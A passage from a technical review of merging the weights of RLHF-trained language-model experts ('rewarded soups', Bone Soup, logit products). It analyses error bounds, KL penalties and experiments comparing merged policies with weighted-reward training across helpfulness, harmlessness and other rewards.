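| 0, ½ and 1 (one added policy) | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (Bone Soup, b = 0.8) | 0.156 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 (Bone Soup, b = 0.6) | 0.273 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |

Mixed rewards thus make the straight line a good approximation in the middle of the curve, but give worse results for users who care about only one reward.

Xie and colleagues motivate the method with a similar example, in which the curvatures are (1, 1) and (1, 4). With equal preference weights, a soup with λ = μ falls 0.9 short of the optimum, while averaging policies trained at m = 0.4 and m = 0.6 falls only 0.0006 short. Much of the soup's shortfall comes from setting λ = μ when the rewards have different scales along the segment. Moving λ_2 from 0.5 to 0.71 reduces the gap to 0.26 without further training.

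On Llama 2 7B, Bone Soup raised the hypervolume from the rewarded soup's 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness and humour. On question answering with the smaller T5-large, it also raised the hypervolume for all three pairs of factuality, relevance and completeness. For factuality and relevance, for example, the hypervolume rose from 0.28 to 0.35. But two other differences from the rewarded soup could explain part of these gains.

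One explanation is that training on mixed rewards was more stable. When T5-large trained on factuality alone, its KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply and triggered early stopping. A policy trained mainly on factuality, with some weight on the other rewards, scored higher on factuality than this expert. That could not happen if the expert had maximised its own reward, so the soup's endpoints were poor before any merging. Xie and colleagues also tried eight other mixing matrices on question answering, and all of them ranked above the rewarded soup on all three pairs. Better training and a better position on the curve would explain that result equally well.

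The other difference is that an extra step after merging moves the policy 10% to 50% further from the reference policy. For a log-linear policy, this has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. The reported rewards leave out the penalty, so the step can raise the whole front without improving the trade-off between rewards. In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness, Xie and colleagues confirmed that the step improved Bone Soup's front.

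Choosing b takes extra training, since Xie and colleagues train each of the three candidates for 20% of the full number of steps. Adding a reward later also takes more training than in a rewarded soup, which needs one new expert. Every policy in Bone Soup trains on a share of every reward, so the developer has to retrain them all.

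## Assumptions that RLHF training breaks

The theorems that support soups assume that each expert maximises a known objective, that all experts share the same KL penalty, and that the model's logits are linear in its weights. Real training runs violate all of these assumptions. Some violations do little harm, while others remove the guarantee entirely.

### Experts that stop short of the optimum

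RLHF runs rarely converge. Developers stop them when the compute budget runs out, or sooner, because long training pushes the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

In one simple case, a soup of experts stopped early isn't optimal but still matches weighted-reward training. Suppose the rewards are quadratic with the same curvature H, and θ_i is the exact optimum for reward i. A gradient step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ + 2ηH(θ_i − θ), which is linear in θ and θ_i. If every expert starts at θ_0 and takes the same number of steps, averaging the experts with λ = μ gives exactly the weights that a weighted-reward run would have after that many steps. The match fails if one expert trains for longer than another, if the curvatures differ, or if the optimiser is Adam, which scales each weight's step by that weight's gradient history.

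For policies under a KL penalty, Theorem 4 of Shi and colleagues guarantees that the normalised product Π_i π_i^μ_i falls short of the best weighted objective by at most 2e^C·L. Here L is the largest error in any expert's log-probabilities, and C is an upper limit on KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖π_i*), where π_i is the expert that training produced and π_i* is the exact optimum for reward i. (The formula does not contain β, so we have to measure rewards in units of β.)

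The RLHF penalty does not guarantee that C is small. The penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), an average over the policy's own responses, while C limits the divergence in the other direction, which is large whenever an expert almost never gives a response that the reference policy often gives. In the three-response example with β = 0.05, the first divergence is 1.06 and the second is 7.2, which makes e^C about 1,400. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because the penalty and early stopping keep policies close to the reference policy. Early stopping keeps π_i near the reference policy, but it has no effect on π_i*, and it tends to increase L.

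The factor e^C is unnecessary. Hamidieh and colleagues note in PoEM that every policy is exactly optimal for some reward, β·log(π_i/π_ref), which they call its implicit reward. The product of the experts is then exactly optimal for the weighted sum of their implicit rewards, however badly training went. If this sum is within ε of the true blended reward on every response, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, then replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's objective by at most ε. Applying this bound to both the true optimum and the product shows that the product's objective is at most 2ε below the optimum.

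Under the conditions of Theorem 4, ε is at most βL, so the gap is at most 2βL. A sharper version of the argument by Hamidieh and colleagues gives βL²/2. For β = 1, L = 0.5 and C = 2, the three bounds are 7.4, 1 and 0.125.

L itself can still be large. It covers whole responses, so an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 5 over 500 tokens. It also covers responses that an expert rarely gives. In the weak-penalty example, if an expert assigned a probability of 0.01% to a response whose correct probability is two in a billion, its L would be about 11.

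Wang and colleagues measure the experts' errors differently. Their Theorem 6.1 assumes that each of two experts is within ε of the maximum of its own penalised objective. The gap for the product policy is then at most a constant times

(μ_1A^μ_2 + μ_2B^μ_1 + 1/p_min²)·ε.

Here the coverage coefficients A and B are the largest values of π_1(y|x)/π_2(y|x) and its inverse. A coefficient is large when one expert has almost stopped giving a response that the other still gives. The last term contains p_min, the smallest probability that either expert assigns to any response of interest, because ε depends mostly on the responses that an expert gives often. An expert can therefore have a tiny ε and still be far wrong about a rare response that matters for the compromise.

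In the three-response example with equal preference weights, the factor in front of ε is about 36 for β = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for β = 0.05. Even for a single token, a probability of 0.001 makes the last term one million. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about experts that assign very low probability to each other's likely responses than for calculating an error.

Measured errors are much smaller than these worst cases. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated GRPO training on nine combined rewards with a different seed. The second run and the combined experts matched the first run's reward gain with the same median error, although the second run was closer on six of the nine rewards. Some of the apparent error from combining experts is therefore no larger than the variation between training runs.

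Over-optimisation is a separate problem. If an expert exploits a flaw in its reward model, the theorems still apply, but they guarantee trade-offs between the flawed scores, which may differ from the trade-offs between real helpfulness and harmlessness.

### From averaged logits to averaged weights

Both error bounds apply to products of the experts' probabilities. A soup averages weights instead, so its bound needs one more term. Let D be the largest difference between log π_soup(y|x) and Σμ_i log π_i(y|x), again ignoring anything that depends only on the prompt. By the implicit-reward argument, the soup's gap is then at most β(L + D)²/2.

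D is zero for a log-linear policy with single-token responses. In general, it comes from the network's non-linearity and the separate normalisation at every token. Wang and colleagues do not bound either source, and say only that their analysis is instructive because averaging weights resembles averaging outputs. Lemma 4 of Rame and colleagues shows that the non-linear part shrinks with the square of the distance between the experts, but does not give its size for a particular language model.

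Hamidieh and colleagues measured the effect of normalising at every token. They sampled 96-token responses from combined GRPO experts, then reweighted the samples to imitate the exact product over whole responses. The two distributions differed by a KL divergence of 0.6 to 2.7, but the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the token-by-token version was closer to the policy trained on the combined reward. Normalisation therefore did much less harm in these experiments than in the two-token counterexample. The rewards measured properties of the whole response, such as vocabulary diversity and readability, so a wrong first token matters less than it would in a choice between refusing and helping.

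### Weak and unequal penalties

The log-linear theorem needs a KL penalty of known strength. Recent work often sets β very low. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, for example, used 0.001 to train language models on tasks such as mathematics and coding. At the exact optimum, a reward difference of one point multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(1/β):

| β | Where used | Change in odds per reward point |
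|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Rame and colleagues, text tasks other than summarisation | 148 |
| 0.05 | Rame and colleagues, summarisation | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | Hamidieh and colleagues, mathematics and tool use | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.001 | Ren and colleagues | 10⁴³⁴ |

Reward scales differ between these studies, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But no training run comes close to changing the odds by a factor of 10⁴³⁴. At such a low β, training length and learning rate determine how far the policy moves, and the penalty has little influence.

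Some runs have no KL penalty. Hamidieh and colleagues list this as one way practice can depart from their theory, and they trained their own image-generation experts without the penalty. Without it, any policy that gives only top-scoring responses is optimal. The theory then doesn't determine the probabilities of the other responses, which may include the best compromise. Interpolation has a different justification for very short runs, because averaging the weights after one gradient step on each reward is equivalent to taking one step on the weighted reward. This argument weakens as training continues.

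Training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct, also tends to stop before reaching the penalised optimum. Ren and colleagues prove that the average size of the advantage, which scales each update, goes to zero as the policy approaches the maximum reward. With rewards of 0 or 1 and GRPO's normalisation, the average absolute advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)) when the policy succeeds with probability p. It falls from 1 at p = 0.5 to 0.44 at p = 0.95 and 0.20 at p = 0.99. A learned helpfulness score usually has no such maximum, so updates may not shrink this way in ordinary RLHF.

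Penalties can also differ between experts without the developer choosing different values. Hamidieh and colleagues used an adaptive penalty for their experts trained on reward models, starting at 0.001 and adjusting it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Two experts can therefore finish with different values of β, which means the optimal coefficients must be rescaled. Combining these experts' probabilities still recovered most of the reward gain from training on the blended reward. Training lasted only 232 steps, which probably helped keep the experts near the reference policy.

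### How models trained by reinforcement learning merge

The approximations behind the positive results work best when fine-tuning makes small, compatible changes. Three studies from 2026 seem to conflict about the changes that reinforcement learning makes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, concluded that models trained on checkable rewards merge badly because their sparse updates are nearly orthogonal. Ren and colleagues concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning merge better than supervised ones. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, found that standard merging weakens the updates of agents trained with reinforcement learning.

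| Study | Models | Tasks | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Three pairs of public 7B checkpoints | Mathematics for both models | Mean score of the two parents | Plain average 3 to 9 points lower on GSM8K and 12 to 18 lower on MATH |
| Ren and colleagues | Pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models | Two of mathematics, coding, instructions, puzzles and ranking | Each specialist on its own task | Plain average 17% lower, against 22% for supervised models |
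| Yuan and colleagues | Three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Coding, tool use and long-context memory | Each specialist in its own domain | Task arithmetic averages 58.3, specialists 64.4 |

Wu and colleagues make the same comparison as the definition of connectivity. Plain averaging violated connectivity for all three 7B pairs on both GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The merged models also scored below the parents' shared starting model, which reached 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. Halving the two updates would not by itself explain why the merged models scored below the starting model, since two helpful updates should still help at half strength.

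Orthogonality alone doesn't explain why averaging does harm either. In a linearised model, two orthogonal weight updates can change the outputs in the same way, so their average makes that change in full. Hamidieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 GRPO experts. The weight updates were nearly orthogonal, but the changes in log-probability used only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Experts can learn related behaviour through different weights. Averaging them becomes harmful if the network is also non-linear over the distance between them, as in the counterexample where each expert uses its own hidden unit.

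The size of these failures is uncertain because different developers trained the public checkpoints with different data and algorithms. Answer formatting may also have affected the scores, since one of the smaller models that Wu and colleagues tested got 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K. Their supervised comparison is also weak. The merged 7B supervised model scored 71.9% on MATH, 13.4 points above its parents' mean, but one parent had fallen to 45.5%. The other parent and the starting model scored about the same as the merged model.

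Reinforcement learning updates may look sparse partly because they are small. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 47% to 86% of weights unchanged, but they compared weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller updates can disappear through rounding. Ren and colleagues measured a total update size of 0.78 for reinforcement learning on mathematics and 6.50 for supervised training. However, they used a learning rate five times higher for supervised training, so the training method alone does not account for the difference.

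Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, coding and instruction following before reinforcement learning, so the specialists already shared some skill in these tasks. Plain averaging lowered the three scores by only 4% to 6%. On puzzles, which were not part of this fine-tuning, it lowered the score by 56%, from 85.2% for the specialist to an average of 37.8% for the merged models. Connectivity requires each merged model to reach at least half the specialist's score, or 42.6%, even if the other parent solves no puzzles. The average was below that, so at least one pair must have violated connectivity.

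Yuan and colleagues merged three agents whose updates changed 3.2%, 46.2% and 54.3% of the weights. Many of these weights changed in only one agent, and averaging the three models divides such a change by three. When Yuan and colleagues applied only the changes unique to one agent, performance improved in that agent's domain and hardly changed elsewhere. Shrinking these changes to a third removed much of the improvement. Their merging method, RAM, keeps the unique changes at full strength and averages the rest. It scored 64.8, and a version that amplifies the unique changes scored 66.6.

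RAM scored below plain averaging on both benchmarks for all three 7B pairs of checkpoints that Wu and colleagues studied. This fits the view that the studies found different problems, with updates being diluted when agents learn separate skills and incompatible when independently trained models learn the same skill. The training recipe and the shared starting point seem to matter at least as much as whether the models were trained with reinforcement learning.

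None of this directly tests a rewarded soup. An agent for coding and tool use should ideally match both specialists, so weakening either specialist's update is a loss. But when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict over the same response, no policy can match both experts, and a soup has to weaken each update to reach a compromise. In that case, the soup should be compared with a policy trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, which none of the three studies included.

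### Prompts, scales and features

Experts trained on different prompts may need different coefficients on different prompts. Let d_i(x) be the frequency of prompt x in expert i's training data. If each reward counts only on its own data, the ideal coefficient for expert i at prompt x is

μ_id_i(x) / Σ_jμ_jd_j(x).

A soup has to use the same λ on every prompt, which is why it missed the optimum in the linearised example with different mixtures of everyday and hazardous prompts.

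If the user wants both rewards to count on every prompt, unequal prompt frequencies don't harm experts that are optimal on every prompt. But training only on everyday questions doesn't guarantee that an expert will respond optimally to hazardous requests. Hamidieh and colleagues trained their helpfulness and harmlessness experts on the same prompts, about half of them harmful requests. They have not tested whether experts trained on different prompts combine as well.

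Reward scales are easier to correct, because the right λ can compensate for them. On three blends of helpfulness and harmlessness, Hamidieh and colleagues compared the true preference weights with weights fitted using the experts' log-ratios. The median error in the reward gain was 22% with the true weights and 7% with the fitted ones. Three blends are too few to show that fitting is generally better, and on the 32 combined GRPO rewards the true weights did better.

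The assumption of linearity conflicts with the assumption that the features can express every reward. Wang and colleagues trained summarisation models for many preference weights at once, and compared versions that varied different parts of the network. The theory best fits the version that varied only the final linear layer, because averaging that layer's weights is identical to averaging logits. But in their 2024 experiments with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, this version reached only a small region of the Pareto front. Versions that varied the attention layers or the whole network covered much more of the front. The final layer's features were apparently too limited to express the trade-off, but the exact theorem does not cover the more flexible versions.

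### Checks before merging

A developer can test several of these assumptions with the experts already trained. At the exact optimum for reward i, r_i equals β·log(π_i/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The regression that Hamidieh and colleagues use to predict new rewards can therefore also test an expert on its own reward. The developer samples several responses per prompt, subtracts each prompt's average from the rewards and log-ratios, and regresses the rewards on the log-ratios. Hamidieh and colleagues fit stable weights with about 100 prompts and four responses per prompt.

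| Assumption | Check | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is optimal for its reward | The regression explains most of the reward's variation on new prompts | Can miss rare responses, including exploits |
| Experts have equal effective penalties | The regressions have similar slopes, since each slope estimates β | Unreliable if the regression fits poorly |
| Experts share prompts | Compare the training sets | Does not show how an expert behaves on prompts outside its training set |
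| Rewards have comparable scales | Score each expert on the other's reward and compare the losses | Gives the right λ only if the rewards are roughly quadratic |

No practical test covers all the tangent features of a large model. Low explained variation in the first check could mean that the features cannot express the reward or that training stopped too soon.

Averaging weights takes little time, so the developer can also test the soup itself. One test is to compare log π_soup with Σμ_i log π_i on sampled responses, which estimates typical differences but not the worst case D. Another test estimates the soup's distance from the optimum without a weighted-reward run. For any policy π, define the residual

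δ(x, y) = Σμ_ir_i(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

For the optimal policy, δ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues show that, for combined experts, the KL divergence from the optimum is approximately Var(δ)/(2β²), where the variance is over the policy's own responses to the same prompt. Their derivation also applies to a policy with averaged weights. Multiplying by β gives an estimate of the gap in the penalised objective, Var(δ)/(2β), averaged over prompts. In the two-token example, the estimate is 0.15 and the true gap is 0.18.

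This approximation needs residuals that vary little compared with β, so it is of little use when β is 0.001. It can also miss a rare response with a very large residual. Even when it is accurate, it measures the gap to the best possible policy, which weighted-reward training may not reach either. A fairer standard is the same gap calculated for each expert on its own reward. If the soup's gap is no larger than the experts' gaps, imperfect training is probably a bigger problem than averaging.

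## How closely measured fronts match weighted-reward training

Researchers can test a soup directly by training policies on several weightings of the rewards and checking whether interpolation reaches the same scores. This takes the many training runs that a soup is meant to avoid, so some studies train only one weighted-reward policy or use a different baseline.

### The original tests

In 2023, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7b to summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for faithfulness to the source. They trained one expert per reward and a series of weighted-reward policies. They then compared the front from interpolating the experts' weights with the front from the weighted-reward policies by hypervolume, which they defined as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

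| Task | Rewards | Soup | Weighted-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE (text overlap) | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The soup's area was 8% larger for news summaries and 1% smaller for Reddit summaries. Differences this small could come from random variation between runs, which Rame and colleagues examined for captioning but not for summaries. On their other language tasks, they trained a single policy on equally weighted rewards, and the soup's front passed through that policy's scores. For a simulated running humanoid, the weighted-reward policy was slightly better than the soup.

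The choice of rewards made a larger difference. In captioning, the soup's front was clearly better for BLEU4 and ROUGE, two similar measures of text overlap. Weighted-reward training was better when one of the rewards was METEOR, which also credits synonyms. Training on METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, the soup did better with two aesthetic rewards, but weighted-reward training did better when a reward for avoiding unsafe images was added. That reward conflicts with the aesthetic ones because its detector flags low-quality images less often.

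This pattern only weakly supports the prediction that the gap grows with curvature mismatch. Rame and colleagues judged the similarity of two rewards by whether training on one improved the other, and did not measure curvature. The curvature measurements on Llama 3.1 8B do not provide the missing evidence, because they came from supervised experts with no reward front to compare.

### Losses at intermediate preferences

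The theory also predicts that the soup's gap is zero when one reward has all the weight and positive in between. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found this pattern in news summarisation with T5-base (220 million parameters). Their three rewards measured word overlap with a reference summary, factual support from the article, and overall quality. At each of 13 preference weightings, they compared the soup with a method that also averages three sets of weights with λ = μ, but trains them jointly on many randomly drawn weightings. The soup was better when one reward had all the weight and worse at the intermediate weightings.

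Both methods produce their policies by averaging weights, so the result is evidence about the endpoints. Weight averages can give better compromises than the soup's if the endpoints are trained for that purpose. Users who care about only one reward then get worse performance, as they do with the policies trained on mixed rewards in the two-weight example.

The training budget may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues split 30,000 training steps equally among the experts, so with three experts each received 10,000, while the joint method used all 30,000. But each expert still outscored the joint method on the reward it was trained on, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The joint method kept its advantage with models of 60 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

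The helpful-assistant experiment by Shi and colleagues, also from 2024, does not show a peak in the middle. It has no weighted-reward runs for three rewards, but it compares averaging the experts' weights with combining their logits. The two methods would be equivalent for a log-linear policy. The table gives the weighted scores for some of the ten mixed preference weightings.

| Weights for helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Averaged weights | Combined logits | Difference |
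|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.19 | −0.08 |

The difference depends mainly on how much helpfulness counts. At all ten weightings, the averaged policy was more helpful, less harmless and less funny than the policy with combined logits. Setting λ = μ when averaging weights therefore favours helpfulness, and a developer could partly correct this by choosing a different λ.

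At equal weights, the averaged policy also violated connectivity on two rewards, scoring 0.22 for harmlessness and 0.46 for humour when the three experts averaged 0.31 and 0.60. The humour expert alone had an equally weighted score of 0.66, higher than either way of combining the experts. These scores leave out the KL penalty, so they do not contradict the log-linear theorem. But a user who weighs the three scores equally and doesn't care about the penalty should choose λ = (0, 0, 1), so a low score at λ = μ is poor evidence that the soup lacks a good policy.

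### Three rewards with equal weight

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* reports a more recent direct comparison on text, small molecules and DNA. Each task had three rewards with equal preference weights. The text task used Llama-3.2-3B, and the other two used GPT-2 models pre-trained on molecules and DNA sequences. The table gives the average of the three rewards.

| Task | Weighted-reward training | Soup | Repeated merging |
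|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.573 |
| Small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |

The soup did at least as well as weighted-reward training on all three tasks, but the comparison favoured the soup. Each expert trained for as many steps as the weighted-reward policy, so the soup used three times as much training. For summaries, the soup's score is also the best from seven merges with different coefficients.

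For the molecule and DNA results, each model generated 10,000 samples, and the average includes only those that no other sample from the same model dominated. This makes sense in drug design, where a few excellent molecules are worth more than a good average. But these samples form a front of outputs from one policy, while the theorems concern a front of policies. The results therefore don't measure expected reward, which can be poor even when a policy's best samples are excellent.

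The last column shows the paper's own method, which averages the experts every m steps and continues training each of them from the average. With plain gradient descent, m = 1 is weighted-reward training, and setting m to the total number of steps gives a soup. The experiments used values in between, such as merging every 40 steps in a run of 160. For summaries, these intermediate values gave a higher average reward than either extreme, so the weighted-reward run had not found the policy with the highest average reward.

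For strongly convex losses with bounded gradients, the paper proves that the method's gap to the weighted optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T for a fixed m, where T is the number of steps. The bound contains a term proportional to (m − 1)²/T. For a soup, m = T, so this term grows with longer training and the guarantee does not apply. This is consistent with the quadratic examples, in which perfectly trained experts with unequal curvatures still leave a gap.

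### Mixing preference data instead

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing training data. The goals were helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the comparison used ten preference datasets and two families of language models. The paper concluded that merging was better overall. Its own merging method gained 2–5% over data mixing and 1–3% over earlier merging methods.

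Those gains do not measure how well a soup recovers the front. Unlike plain averaging, the method splits the change in each layer's weight matrix into its main directions, rescales them, and keeps more directions in layers where fewer weights changed. The baseline is trained on pooled preference data, which is not equivalent to weighted-reward training. The study is more useful to a developer choosing between these two methods.

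### A frontier in code generation

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, tested interpolation on larger models that learned competitive programming through reinforcement learning. The reward R_k is 1 if a program passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k, and 0 otherwise. A low k rewards programs that work on small inputs even if they are too slow for large ones. They trained a separate policy for each k from 2 to 6, and another rewarded only when its program passed every test. They repeated this for reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and agentic coding in a terminal. Within each of these settings, all the runs started from the same supervised model.

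Every policy was then evaluated on the full set of tests. On hard problems, policies with stricter rewards exceeded the time or memory limit less often but wrote more incorrect programs. Interpolating between a policy with a loose reward and one with a strict reward traced the same trade-off as the separately trained policies, with two training runs instead of six. This held for all three kinds of task with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only for reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model.

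The match is easier to achieve than it looks. Every program is either correct, over the resource limit, incorrect, or unreadable. The percentage of correct programs was nearly the same for all the trained and interpolated policies, and unreadable programs were rare between the endpoints. The percentages of incorrect and over-limit programs must therefore add up to nearly the same total for every policy. Any policy with a similar percentage of correct programs will lie close to the same line, however it was trained.

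Interpolation kept the success rate steady while the failures shifted smoothly from one kind to the other. Other merged models have done much worse, including the averages of the pairs of mathematics checkpoints, which performed worse than their shared starting model. But this result tests whether performance holds up between the endpoints more than whether the interpolated models are optimal.

Zheng and colleagues also did not train the policies between the endpoints on weighted rewards. An equal blend of the loosest and strictest rewards gives half credit to a program that passes only the smallest tests. R_4 gives the same program no credit if it fails on an input of length 5,000, and full credit if it fails only on inputs of length 10,000 or more. The experiment therefore compared interpolation with training on a series of intermediate rewards, so λ = μ has no direct meaning in it.

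Nested rewards are probably a favourable case for interpolation. A program that passes every test earns full credit under every R_k, so a sufficiently capable model could maximise all the rewards at once. The rewards trade off against each other only near the limit of a model's ability. For reasoning alone, the larger model showed this trade-off on hard problems but not medium ones, while the smaller model already showed it on medium problems. By contrast, helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict over a request for a poison recipe however capable the model is.

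The success rate can also stay steady while the policy solves different problems. As Zheng and colleagues varied the interpolation coefficient, including values beyond the endpoints, the resulting policies solved 24.4% of hard problems at every setting, 28.5% at none and the remaining 47.2% at only some. Sampling ten programs per problem introduces some randomness, but neighbouring settings shared more than 80% of their solved problems, while the most distant ones shared only about 55%. Under the log-linear theorem, interpolation gives the same policy as weighted-reward training, which is a stronger result than matching points on a front can establish.

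The success rate also stayed nearly flat beyond both endpoints, over coefficients from −0.5 to 1.5. At a coefficient of 2, as far beyond the strict policy as the loose one is behind it, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's on the 141 problems that both solved. By contrast, when Shi and colleagues extrapolated from two experts trained from Alpaca-7B, the resulting model produced meaningless text at coefficients of (3, −2). At more extreme coefficients, the programming models also broke down, mostly by running out of tokens before finishing an answer.

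### Averaging also removes noise

With perfect training, a soup could at best match weighted-reward training on the weighted objective. Rame and colleagues speculate that soups sometimes do better because averaging reduces the random variation between training runs.

The quadratic model gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose each run ends at its optimum plus an independent random error with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let H̄ = Σ_iμ_iH_i be the curvature of the weighted objective. A weighted-reward run then loses tr(H̄Σ) on average, where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries. In a soup, the experts' errors partly cancel, which reduces this loss to (Σ_iλ_i²)·tr(H̄Σ), but the soup also has the gap that comes from unequal curvatures. On average, the soup wins if

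gap < (1 − Σ_iλ_i²)·tr(H̄Σ).

For two experts, the factor in brackets is 2λ_1λ_2, which is largest at the midpoint. Averaging therefore removes the most noise at intermediate coefficients, where the curvature gap also tends to be large. A measured front shows only the net result of these two effects, so if the soup matches weighted-reward training, the curvatures may be equal and the noise small, or a large curvature gap and a large reduction in noise may have cancelled.

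In the two-weight example with curvatures (4, 1) and (1, 4), the gap at equal preferences is 0.45. The soup scores higher on average than the policy trained on the weighted reward only if the random error in each weight has a standard deviation above 0.42, which is large given that the experts are only 1 apart in each weight. Noise could easily hide a smaller gap, especially with more experts, since averaging five equally weighted experts removes 80% of the expected loss from noise, compared with 50% for two.

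In one image-generation experiment, imperfect experts helped the soup. Rame and colleagues mixed 10% or 20% of the other expert's weights into the expert for one aesthetic reward. The resulting policies scored higher on that reward than the expert itself, which would be impossible if the expert had maximised it. Random error could explain the higher scores, but so could stopping the expert's training too early.

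A fairer control would average several weighted-reward runs, using the same number of runs and coefficients as the soup. If the random errors have the same covariance in every run, noise hurts both averages equally, and the difference between them is the gap. In a related captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues trained two experts per reward and averaged each pair before interpolating between the rewards. They found that averaging within a reward and interpolating between rewards complemented each other.

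Noise can grow as more models are merged. Yang and colleagues merged three, six, nine and twelve models, split equally among three goals, and found that filtering out unusually large weight changes helped more as the number of models grew. They attribute this to accumulated noise from the preference data. Their merging formula adds the models' main changes instead of averaging them, so independent errors can build up.

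### Limits of the baseline and the metric

Weighted-reward training is itself imperfect. Lu and colleagues compared fixed reward weights with reward weights that they adjusted by gradient during training. The adjusted weights gave better fronts under two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE, and improved two of the three objectives under a third, RLOO. A soup that matches runs with fixed reward weights may therefore still be some way from the best trade-offs training can reach.

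The Reddit summarisation experiment by Shi and colleagues gave a similar result. Combining the logits of two Llama 2 7B experts generally gave a better front than weighted-reward training. One explanation is that the weighted-reward runs, which lasted only 100 batches, stopped short of the optimum. But the plotted rewards leave out the KL penalty, so the combined policy may instead have gained reward by moving further from the reference policy.

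Hypervolume depends on the units of the rewards and the choice of reference point, so 0.367 for news and 1.176 for Reddit do not show that the soup did worse on Reddit. Two fronts can also have the same hypervolume even when one is better for users who care mostly about helpfulness and the other for those who care mostly about harmlessness.

The number of policies matters too. If two quadratic rewards have equal curvature and are scaled so that each expert loses 1 on the other's reward, the soup is exactly optimal. The table gives the area that a set of evenly spaced policies dominates, measured from the point where both losses are 1. A larger area is better.

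| Policies on the same front | Dominated area |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.727 |
| 11 | 0.797 |
| Every policy on the front | 0.833 |

If a study evaluates 11 interpolated policies but trains five weighted-reward policies, the interpolated policies would appear to have a 10% advantage, even though all 16 policies lie on the same front. Drawing lines between the trained policies reduces this effect but assumes that policies exist on those lines.

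Rame and colleagues also used a measure that is closer to coverage. For each preference weighting, they found the best weighted reward that any available policy achieved, then averaged over all weightings. By this measure, weighted-reward training needed many more than two runs to match two experts and their interpolations. This shows that a soup is useful when only a few training runs are possible, but not how the two methods compare when a developer trains a separate policy for every user.

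### Changing the KL penalty

The theory predicts that a stronger KL penalty makes the soup's relative gap smaller. Wang and colleagues plotted fronts at two penalty strengths, α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, but did not compare the sizes of the gaps. Their objective was (1 − α) times the reward minus α times the KL divergence, which is equivalent to β = α/(1 − α), so β was 11 times as large at α = 0.1. If both penalties were strong enough for the local estimate to apply, the bound on the avoidable share of the soup's loss would be about 120 times smaller at α = 0.1. However, the smaller penalty may well be too weak for the estimate.

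They did test a related prediction, that moving part of the way back to the reference weights is equivalent to raising β. For a log-linear policy trained with penalty α_min, the exact share of the reference weights for a larger penalty α is

(α − α_min) / (α(1 − α_min)).

With α_min = 0.01 and a penalty of α = 0.1, the theoretical rule gives the reference weights a 91% share. A simpler rule that sets the share equal to α gives them 10%. In experiments with one reward, the theoretical rule spread the policies more evenly between high reward and low KL divergence, which supports the prediction. But Wang and colleagues trained the endpoints together with each rule, so the result does not show how well the formula works for an expert trained in the ordinary way.

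WARP, a 2024 method for training on a single reward, applies the same idea to ordinary experts. It merges policies from several runs and then interpolates from the merged weights towards the initial ones. The interpolated policies had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the checkpoints along a training run. The log-linear theory predicts something stronger, that each interpolated policy is optimal for some larger β. An early checkpoint from a run with a small β is generally not optimal for any β, so doing better than these checkpoints does not confirm the prediction. Merging several runs may also have improved the trade-off by reducing noise.

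None of these experiments measures how the gap between a soup and weighted-reward training changes with β. That would require training the experts and the weighted-reward policies at several values of β, with enough repeated runs to separate the gap from noise.
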